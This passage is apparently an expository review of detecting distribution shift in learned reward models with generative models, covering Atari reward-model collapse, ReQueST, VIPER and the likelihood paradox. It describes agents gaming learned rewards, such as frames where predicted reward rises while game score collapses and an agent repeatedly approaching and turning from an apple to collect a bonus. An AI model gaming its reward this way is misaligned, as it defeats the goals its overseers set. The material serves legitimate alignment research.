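# Using generative models of observations to detect distribution shift in learned reward models

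## Why learned reward models fail on unfamiliar observations

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good an outcome is. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula, for example when they want a chatbot to give helpful answers. People compare or label examples, or demonstrate the task, and the network learns to predict their judgements. An agent then learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

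A reward model tends to be accurate only on inputs like its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. An agent that optimises a reward model causes this shift itself, because it changes its behaviour to get higher scores and so produces situations that no person judged.

One proposed remedy adds a generative model, which learns how data are distributed and can produce new samples. Developers fit it to realistic observations, meaning the inputs that the agent or reward model receives, such as camera images, sensor readings or text. If the generative model assigns a new observation a low probability, the system does not automatically trust the reward model's output. Few experiments have tested exactly this arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from related uses, in which the detector protects an agent's policy or a learned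 model of the environment, or only sorts images.

### Learning a reward, then optimising it

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. Their reward model took in four stacked video frames and returned one number. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and marked the better one. In most runs the annotator was a program that consulted the true score, which let the researchers check what the network had learned. They assumed that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

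P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R_A is the predicted reward summed over clip A. Training adjusted the network until these probabilities fitted the labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

Optimising a policy against a learned reward model can make the model's predictions less reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, distinguishes the distribution of responses the reward model learns from and the distribution the optimised policy generates, which may put weight on outputs that were rare or absent in the labelled data. Accurate predictions on the first distribution do not guarantee accurate predictions on the second. Optimisation makes the problem worse because the reward model makes large errors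 in both directions where labels are scarce, and a policy that maximises predicted reward moves towards the outputs whose reward is overestimated.

Ibarz and colleagues showed the effect by freezing the reward model from the best run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The training curves for these games show predicted reward rising while the game score collapses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduced the plot as an example of an agent gaming its reward model.

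The failure persisted only when the feedback was frozen. When the annotator kept labelling clips from the current agent, exploits received bad labels as soon as they became common, and the reward model adjusted. This took little labelling, as the clips covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%.

It is less certain that a detector of unfamiliar observations would have prevented the collapse. Ibarz and colleagues did not measure how unusual the exploited frames were. They also offer a partly different explanation, that the reward model placed rewards imprecisely in time, which an agent can exploit in some games. Such an agent might be seeing ordinary frames.

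Similar curves appear in language models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on medical questions against an automatic grading rubric. A stricter measure of quality rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. Although a rubric is not a learned reward model, this is the same pattern, known as reward over-optimisation, in which further optimisation raises the score while true quality falls. The cause can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology.

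### Why a small training error is not enough

One response is to train the reward model until its error is very small. In a summary of a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri and colleagues analysed when this works. They measured the outcome by regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, scaled so that 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst. They call a training distribution "safe" if every reward model with a small average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

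The paper's main result is that many realistic training distributions are not safe. Suppose a bad behaviour makes up one in a thousand training examples. A reward model can be as wrong as possible about it, rating it best when it is worst, and add only 0.001 to its average error. Optimisation then selects that behaviour. This is called an error-regret mismatch. The paper's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary prose but has hardly ever seen one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

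If the training data give every situation and action some probability, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case, so it becomes impractically small in any large environment. In some environments, no training distribution is safe. If the tolerated error is 1% and a hundred bad policies visit entirely different situations, the data must give at least one of them a share of 1% or less. A version of this result still holds when training penalizes the policy for straying from the initial policy.

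This worst-case analysis proves that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but does not estimate how often training would produce one. The authors expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and leave open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from such models.

### A second model as a guard

A low average error does not show that a reward model is accurate on every input, but the system might be able to detect inputs unlike the training data. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution to distribution shift. As stopgaps, they suggested widening the training data to cover all relevant cases, or detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and deferring to a human operator. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, included a version of OOD detection in which the agent learns to halt when it meets a sufficiently unfamiliar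 state. The reward model then has to be correct only in states the agent classifies as familiar. Neither Leike and colleagues nor Hubinger presented an experiment testing these proposals. Hubinger listed the difficulty of training the detector among the open questions, and noted that confining an agent to a narrow domain limits its usefulness.

In its general form the guard works as follows.

1. Choose a set of reference data and fit a generative model to it. The distribution behind these data is the reference distribution.
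2. Compute a score for each new observation, for example the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability or density that the model assigns to it.
3. Set a threshold. Score some reference observations that the generative model did not train on, and take a low quantile of those scores, such as the 5th percentile.
4. If a new observation scores below the threshold, act on it.

The system can filter the observation by rejecting it, subtracting a penalty from its reward, or handing the decision to a human. It can instead correct the observation by replacing it with a more typical one from the generative model. Some designs allow for the possibility that something unfamiliar is good. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) presents DOSER, a method for agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. DOSER flags unfamiliar actions, suppresses those with poor predicted results and gives a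 bonus to the promising ones. It is designed to protect a policy rather than a reward model, and it depends on a second learned model correctly predicting where an action leads.

A separate model may be needed to detect unfamiliar observations because a reward model's own uncertainty may not reveal them. A reward model learns the features that predict reward, which need not include those that make an observation strange. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in image classification in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck, because it never needed the features that distinguish dogs from vehicles. Li and colleagues argue that generative models also have fundamental limits.

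### What the threshold controls

The quantile in step 3 sets the false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary reference observations that the guard flags by mistake. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) shows how to make this precise. The guard counts how many of v held-out reference observations score no higher than the new one, adds one, and divides by v + 1. If 20 of 999 held-out observations score as low or lower, the result is 21/1000, or 0.021, and a guard with a 5% limit raises the alarm.

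This rule flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average over possible held-out sets. A developer has only one held-out set, so Reehorst and Schniter compute a slightly stricter cut-off that keeps the rate below 5% with, say, 90% confidence. Stronger guarantees like this sometimes reduce the power to detect real outliers (*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, 2021). Even a 5% rate may be too high for an agent that acts continuously, because an episode of 1,000 ordinary frames would produce about 50 false alarms.

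The threshold alone does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs the guard catches. Reehorst and Schniter compared detectors on an image task without a reward model. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar ones came from the larger ImageNet collection. Every detector had a 5% false-alarm rate. The best caught 95.7% of the ImageNet pictures and the worst caught 4.3%, slightly fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch. The detector that did best on ImageNet caught only 54.3% of the pictures from CIFAR-100, which look more like CIFAR-10's.

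Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. This equals the chance that the detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so a detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect dogs, and got an AUROC of 0.537.

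No score detects every distribution shift. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for any test that judges one input at a time, even one that uses the exact reference distribution, there is a different distribution on which it does no better than chance. This is because a score reduces a whole observation to a single number, and two distributions can differ in ways that the number does not record. A claim that a guard "detects distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which shifts.

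### Four families of generative model

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an observation into a short code in a latent space, and a decoder network that reconstructs the observation from that code. Training raises a lower bound on the observation's log-likelihood by making reconstructions accurate while keeping the codes close to a simple distribution. The usual scores for detecting distribution shift are this bound or the reconstruction error alone.

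A normalising flow transforms an observation x through a chain of reversible steps into a point z that follows a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. Because every step is reversible, the model can calculate the density of x exactly. log p(x) equals log p(z) plus a term for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x.

Autoregressive models break an observation into a sequence and predict each piece from those before it. Language models do this with fragments of words, and some image models do it with pixels. The log-likelihood of the observation is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its pieces. Longer texts get lower totals because they have more pieces, so users often divide the total by the length.

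A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that developers add to its training data in varying amounts. To score an observation, one adds noise to it, lets the model restore it, and measures how far the restored version is from the original. DOSER uses this kind of reconstruction error as its score. Diffusion models tend to restore familiar observations well and to pull unfamiliar ones towards something more typical. This tendency also makes them candidates for correcting observations.

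A generative model can assign a high likelihood to an unfamiliar observation. Zhang and colleagues recount that flows and autoregressive models have assigned higher likelihoods to unrelated images than to images like those they trained on.

### Familiar compared with what?

The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of model. At least four references are possible, including the reward model's labelled data, human demonstrations, the initial policy's behaviour, and everything that is physically realistic. The Atari study has all four: annotated clips, recordings of an expert player, trajectories from the agent's first policy, and an emulator that defines which frames the game can produce. The table compares hypothetical moments in Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring rooms, with each reference, assuming that each covers only what it contains.

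| Observation | Labelled clips | Demonstrations | Initial policy | Anything the game can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant room that only the expert reached | Out | In | Out | In |
| An early blunder that no labelled clip shows | Out | Out | In | In |
| A manoeuvre from mid-training that the annotator labelled | In | Out | Out | In |
| A new loop that exploits the reward model | Out | Out | Out | In |
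| A frame with two copies of the player | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The labelled data are the best-justified training set for a generative model that guards a reward model, since the reward model's accuracy was measured on them. But a few thousand pairs of clips, as in this case, are little data for training a generative model. A strict filter based on them would also block much of the novel behaviour that makes reinforcement learning useful. Leike and colleagues stress that loopholes must be distinguished from creative solutions, and cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. The same objection applies to filters based on demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which a filter that allowed only human-like play might have prevented.

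Demonstrations can also differ from the agent's experience for trivial reasons. The researchers had blanked out the on-screen score, but they did so slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. This mismatch cut the agent's scores to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations. It harmed the policy, not the reward model. A generative model fitted to those demonstrations would presumably have flagged every frame the agent saw.

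Physical realism is the most permissive standard. An agent acting in a real game or a real room can only produce observations that are possible there, so a perfect realism filter would never reject them, even if the agent were exploiting a loophole in the reward model. The filter is more useful when another network synthesises the observations, since that network can produce impossible ones.

### A worked example in one dimension

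Suppose an observation is a single number x, and the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2 and then falls. The reward model is linear, and its best fit to these data is x − 0.25. This line fits the training data well, with an average squared error of 0.125, and accounts for about 89% of the variation in true reward.

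An unrestricted optimiser keeps moving along the line towards higher predicted reward, without limit. At x = 6 the model predicts a reward of 5.75, but the true reward is −3. A straight line is a more realistic example than it may seem. Leike and colleagues note that common types of neural network extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the predicted reward goes to plus or minus infinity.

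We can add a filter that rejects any x more than a fixed distance from zero. For a bell curve, this is the same as rejecting observations whose density is below a threshold. Predicted reward rises steadily with x, so the optimiser always stops at the largest x the filter allows.

| Edge of the filter | Ordinary data flagged | Predicted reward at the edge | True reward at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
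| 1 | 32% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 3.75 | 0 |
| 6 | about 2 in a billion | 5.75 | −3 |

A filter with a threshold of 2 gives the best possible result. Raising the threshold to 4 loses the whole gain, even though it produces far fewer false alarms, flagging only about one ordinary observation in 16,000. The choice of threshold would hardly matter for an agent that wandered at random, but it matters for an optimiser, which ends up at whatever observations the filter fails to exclude.

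The best edge for the filter also depends on the true reward. If the true reward were x − x²/8, the best edge would be 4, where the true reward is 2, and the filter at 2 would limit the agent to a reward of 1.5. The training observations are identical in both cases, and so is any generative model fitted to them. Choosing the edge therefore requires labels or some other information about the reward.

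A soft penalty has the same problem, except that the developer has to choose a weight instead of an edge. Suppose the optimiser maximises x − 0.25 + λ log p(x), where λ is the penalty's weight. For the bell curve, log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the slope of the total is 1 − λx and the optimum is x = 1/λ. With λ = 1/2 the agent stops at 2, with λ = 1/4 at 4, and with λ = 1/6 at 6, where the true reward is −3 again.

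The example also shows the blind spot that Zhang and colleagues proved to exist. Suppose a policy draws x from the original bell curve and makes every negative value positive. Half of the possible observations no longer occur, but x and −x have the same density, so the distribution of scores is unchanged and the detector's AUROC is 0.5. The policy at the edge of the filter, which produces x = 2, is a more extreme case. A thousand observations of exactly 2 in a row plainly did not come from a bell curve, but a filter that checks each one separately will accept them all.

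## Keeping hypothetical trajectories realistic in ReQueST

Besides filtering the observations that a finished reward model scores, a generative model can create situations for people to label while the reward model is still learning. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for doing this called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. ReQueST generates short sequences of imagined behaviour, called queries. A user labels them, and a reward model learns from the labels. The generative model keeps the queries, and therefore the reward model's training data, realistic enough for the user to judge. ReQueST does not check whether the agent's observations are familiar once the agent is acting.

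Reddy and colleagues invent queries because ordinary experience may lack the cases that matter most. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. If one of the tracks is always empty in the training data, a reward model cannot learn whether the user would sacrifice one person to save several, but it could learn this from a single query with people on both tracks.

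### How ReQueST generates a query

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to s_T. ReQueST first fits a generative model to unlabelled trajectories, typically from an agent that acts at random. The model splits the probability of a trajectory into a starting state and a series of steps:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

The first factor measures how plausible the starting state is. The others come from a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. No factor covers the actions themselves, so a trajectory in which a car drives straight off the road can score as well as one in which it stays in its lane, as long as each frame follows from the one before. A trajectory is "realistic" in this sense if it could happen, even if nobody would normally act that way.

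For each query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J is an acquisition function, which estimates how useful the user's labels would be, and λ is the weight on realism. The formula resembles the soft penalty in the one-dimensional example, but it is used to select training examples rather than to restrain an agent. When the states are images, the search represents them with a variational autoencoder's latent codes. It adjusts the codes and the actions by gradient ascent, and the decoder turns the codes into images for the user. Searching in this latent space keeps the images somewhat realistic even when λ is zero.

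Ideally, J would measure how much the labels improve the agent's performance after deployment. Nobody can compute that for realistic problems, so ReQueST uses four substitutes and generates one query with each.

- The first looks for uncertainty. The reward model is an ensemble of four networks, and this function favours trajectories on which they disagree.
- The second maximises predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model overrates.
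- The third minimises predicted reward, to find unsafe states that are rare in ordinary data.
- The fourth maximises novelty, which it measures as distance in latent space from the trajectories that already have labels.

The user marks every step of a query as good, unsafe or neutral, and each category has a fixed reward. ReQueST then retrains the ensemble on all the labels so far and generates four new queries. This continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. Finally, an agent plans by simulating actions in the world model and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

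Reward-maximising queries simulate what an agent optimising the learned reward would later do for real. In one experiment, a point had to move across a square to a goal region. The first demonstrations ran from the lower left corner up and to the right, ending at the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be better still, much like the straight line in the one-dimensional example. The first reward-maximising queries therefore landed in the far corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal. The labels had corrected a false positive, a state that the reward model wrongly rated as good, before any agent could exploit it.

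### Three experiments with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds each. The users were programs that knew the correct labels. In the main baselines, these users labelled only real trajectories from the training environment, which came from an agent that either maximised the current reward model or acted at random.

The simplest task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each query was one image, and the user named the digit. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST classified the test digits much more accurately than the baseline, whose queries could not include them. However, the researchers had trained the generative model on all ten digits, not just the five in the training environment, so it could produce a convincing 3 for the user to label. The experiment shows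 that such queries are useful, but it does not show that a generative model can produce a kind of digit absent from its training data.

In the navigation task, the square also contained a trap. Training runs started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but test runs started in the upper right corner, with the trap between the agent and the goal. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines recognised no unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. The likelihood term played no part in ReQueST's success, because Reddy and colleagues set its weight λ to zero. They also wrote the dynamics by hand. Each query could therefore jump from the starting corner to any point in the square, although a real agent could move at most a hundredth of the square's side in one step.

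In Car Racing, a top-down video game, the agent earns reward for covering new road and loses it for leaving the road. The generative model compressed each 64 × 64 image into 32 numbers and predicted how those numbers would change. ReQueST beat both baselines even though training and test runs started in the same way. The baselines' queries had little variety and seldom showed the car off the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish good driving from bad.

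ReQueST lost its advantage on MNIST and navigation when the researchers tested the reward models in the training environment, where it did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Synthetic queries seem to help when real training trajectories leave out something the agent will need to know.

The researchers also removed the acquisition functions one at a time. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance most consistently on MNIST and navigation. In Car Racing, removing the reward-minimising queries hurt most, because few other queries showed the car off the road. In navigation, removing the reward-maximising queries made no difference, even though they had exposed a false positive in that task. A likely reason is that the novelty queries also ended up in the corners of the square.

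### When realism helps

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to see how much realism mattered. With λ = 0, the search ignores the likelihood. "λ = ∞" is shorthand for a different search that chooses only the starting state and the actions. The world model then generates the rest, so the trajectory always follows the learned dynamics.

| Task | What the generative model learned from | What the training environment lacked | Best λ |
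|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Images of all ten digits | Digits 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| 2D navigation | Nothing, as the dynamics were written by hand | Visits to the trap | 0 |
| Car Racing | Random driving | Nothing by design, though off-road driving was rare | ∞ |

The navigation result is a sanity check, because the researchers compared only the two extremes and designed the task so that λ = 0 would work and requiring strictly feasible trajectories would fail. The Car Racing result is more informative. Queries that departed from the learned dynamics were hard to interpret, and the original search produced incomprehensible videos even when λ was high. The researchers had to start each query from a real frame and restrict the search to mixtures of the next states that the world model proposed. Evidently, weighting likelihood heavily was not enough to make the images realistic.

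A realism constraint appears to help when the reference data cover what the agent will meet, and to hurt otherwise. MNIST fits this pattern because its reference data were broad enough for the constraint to rule out meaningless scribbles without ruling out the digits 0 to 4. If the generative model had seen only 5 to 9, the same constraint would probably have steered queries away from the test digits.

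This makes λ hard to choose in practice. The best value depends on the environment where the agent will work, and ReQueST assumes the developer does not know that environment in advance. The filter's edge in the one-dimensional example was hard to choose for a similar reason.

Simulated users may also have made realism look less important than it is. The simulated user for MNIST was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image with the digit whose known examples look most similar to it. It labels any image, whereas a person shown a scribble might guess or give up.

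### People exploring a 3D arena

A year before ReQueST, Leike and colleagues had warned that generative models might be poor at depicting states the agent had never visited, because those states lie outside the models' training data. The generated videos might omit important details or make no sense to people. The group suggested that feedback in natural language might be more feasible. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the video approach in a harder setting, with human labellers and a first-person view.

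The agent had to collect three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge. To train the world model, 20 contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, producing 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames. The world model learned to predict future frames by minimising the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. The search for queries had no likelihood term. It adjusted the actions, and people saw whatever the world model predicted, which corresponds to λ = ∞.

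People gave feedback as reward sketches, curves drawn with a mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. In only 10 hours, they sketched 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 clips that the search had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay away. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. All the remaining unsafe events were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the trajectories.

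Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory with an unsafe event and repeated the whole procedure, including the labelling. The agent's safety hardly changed. The world model did not need to depict a fall accurately, presumably because people gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. This partly avoids the difficulty that Leike and colleagues foresaw, but it works only if people can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe states are very close to disastrous ones.

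The warning about image quality proved correct. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. The predicted reward fluctuated along with the images. The contractors were told to draw a reward of zero whenever a clip was too blurry to follow, so the reward model learned to treat many unrecognisable frames as neutral. This is a crude way to handle unfamiliar inputs, and it relies on people having seen the same kind of blur during training.

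The agent also exploited a reward bonus. The sketches rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for moments when predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple vanished. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. A realism filter probably wouldn't stop this, because the frames are ordinary views of the arena.

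The reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance. One reason was that the labelled clips did not represent the states the agent later reached. The researchers ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application.

### Using likelihood as the reward itself

In ReQueST, the likelihood says what is realistic and the user says what is good. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the user and let the likelihood do both jobs. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model on recordings of experts and rewards an agent for producing frames that the model finds likely. At each step the reward is

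r = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus.

VIPER has no separate reward model to protect from distribution shift, so the choice of reference data is crucial. A video model trained on random driving would reward random driving. With expert recordings, VIPER came close to expert performance on many of its 28 tasks, which included simulated control, robot tasks and Atari games. It also trained a robot arm on a task that the video model had seen only a different arm perform, so the likelihood was useful even for a new combination of arm and task.

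The exploration bonus is necessary because an agent that only maximises likelihood aims for the most likely sequence, which can be very untypical. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of flipping a coin 1,000 times when it lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand heads is the most likely sequence, about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, but it will almost certainly never happen.

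To match the experts' behaviour as a whole, the agent also has to keep its behaviour varied. The researchers derived this from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which here equals the average negative log-likelihood of the agent's videos minus their entropy, or variety. The exploration bonus stands in for the entropy, and when the researchers removed the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. The filter in the one-dimensional example would accept the same observation a thousand times in a row, and the entropy term also addresses this weakness.

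Other failures came from what the video model scored as likely. The robot arms in the demonstrations barely moved between frames, so the model assigned high likelihood to standing still, and agents learned to do mostly that. Showing the model only every fourth frame helped. In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so when an agent did, the unfamiliar score on the screen disturbed the reward and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made play more stable. The likelihood depends on everything in the image, including details irrelevant to the task, so a filter based on the same model would have flagged a single lost point.

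### Later ways of generating queries

ReQueST's search is slow, and several later methods replace it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes queries from the agent's own planning. The planner samples many action sequences in a world model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Behaviour is poor in early rounds and improves in later ones, so the planner produces varied trajectories without extra computation. People compare two whole trajectories instead of labelling every state.

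*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches over the design of the environment as well as the robot's path through it. It samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far, then looks for a scene, like the trolley problem, in which those functions would lead to different behaviour. It learned more accurate rewards from fewer queries than earlier methods, and people in a user study rated it more highly. For language models, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds adversarial samples to the reward model's training data, much as ReQueST adds reward-maximising queries. The resulting reward models were more robust to hacking.

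The closest successor to ReQueST lets a person create the queries. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) recorded 600 games of Car Racing, trained a world model on them, and had a user drive inside it with the arrow keys, both properly and with deliberate mistakes. Ten drives took five minutes in total and supplied all the material for labelling. By comparison, ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute each 50-step query, or about four hours for 75.

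When both methods used the same kind of label, the human-driven queries were more diverse and the resulting agent earned more reward, although the difference in reward was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). How often the car left the road did not differ significantly. People provided the labels, and Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that a program cannot replace them because the game's reward function does not correspond to frames from a learned simulator. That objection also applies to the original Car Racing experiment.

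The agents still drove surprisingly well when the world model was trained on only 25 games and could barely render a turn, but they could hardly drive when it was trained on 10. Blur may matter less here than in the 3D arena because road and grass are large areas of colour, while the arena's apples are small and easily lost.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed the track's colours after training. The agent still drove well when either the road or the grass had a new colour, but did much worse when both did, most likely because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. A generative model fitted to the original frames could have provided a warning, but they did not test one. It might well have flagged all three recoloured tracks, including the two on which the agent drove well.

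## What "in-distribution" means, after image models preferred the wrong dataset

A density filter can detect unfamiliar observations only if they get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. Researchers long expected this to hold, and Christopher Bishop proposed such a filter in 1994. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on modern generative models, using image datasets with no reward model or agent. Several kinds of model assigned higher likelihoods to an unfamiliar dataset than to the one they were trained on, a result now known as the likelihood paradox.

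### House numbers scored above photographs

The best-known comparison is between CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, and SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Each image in both sets has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a normalising flow called Glow on one dataset and scored held-out images from both. They reported scores in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

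| Glow trained on | Held-out images from the same set | Images from a foreign set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A gap of about one bit per dimension comes to 3,300 bits for a CIFAR-sized image, so the model's density for a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical photograph like those it trained on.

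The autoregressive model PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way on both pairs. Glow also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN after training on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet, but a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Stopping training earlier would not have fixed the problem, and averaging five models did not fix it either. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

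SVHN's training and test sets differ, which complicates the comparison. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) measured the distance between random subsets of the data, using features from a pretrained image classifier. Two subsets of the SVHN training set were 3.3 apart, but a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test set seems to contain more easy images, and models trained on SVHN can give it a higher likelihood than their own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues scored that test set, so the easy images may have widened the likelihood gap they found. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a model trained on CIFAR-10, so the size of this effect is unknown. The paradox also appears in dataset pairs without SVHN, so this flaw cannot fully explain it.

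### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the model's log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference between their average log-likelihoods then depends on how much their pixels vary and on how sharply the log-likelihood curves. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they obtained

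average for SVHN − average for CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ².

The formula has one term for each colour channel. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more CIFAR-10's pixels vary than SVHN's in each channel. The values a₁ to a₃ depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's simple distribution. Because a₁ to a₃ are squared, no term can be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. If this explanation is right, moving all pixels towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

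The approximation is crude and treats pixels one at a time. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance in every direction, yet the two do not overlap. They found that a network with three hidden units could tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN with over 95% accuracy on each. The images are therefore easy to tell apart, which leaves open why the likelihood fails to separate them.

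### Four ways to draw the boundary

People use at least four definitions of the in-distribution region, and these can classify the same input differently. The table applies each definition to the earlier one-dimensional example, in which the training data follow a standard normal distribution, the reward model predicts x − 0.25 and the true reward is x − x²/4.

| Region | x is inside if | In the example |
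|---|---|---|
| Support | The density p(x) is above zero | Every number |
| Density level set | p(x) is above a threshold, set here so that the region holds 95% of the data | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Typical set | log p(x) is close to its average over the data, again with a margin that covers 95% | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Accurate set | The reward model's error is at most 0.75 | −2 to 2 |

The support, the region where the density is above zero, is of little use to a filter. Bell curves and most deep density models have positive density everywhere, so no input falls outside the support. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability in any such distribution. The level set, which contains the points above a density threshold, is the smallest of these by volume and is one reasonable choice among them.

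The accurate set comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines a classifier's scope as the inputs on which it is correct. A reward model outputs a number, so the definition needs a tolerance for error. Of the four regions, only the accurate set depends on the true reward. If the true reward were x − x²/8, a refitted linear model would stay within the tolerance out to about x = 2.65, and the other three regions would not change.

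### A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions

The level set and the typical set coincide in the one-dimensional example, but they come apart in a space as large as that of a CIFAR-10 image. Take 3,072 independent numbers, each from a standard bell curve, and call the list z. Its log density is

log p(z) = −1,536 log 2π − ‖z‖²/2,

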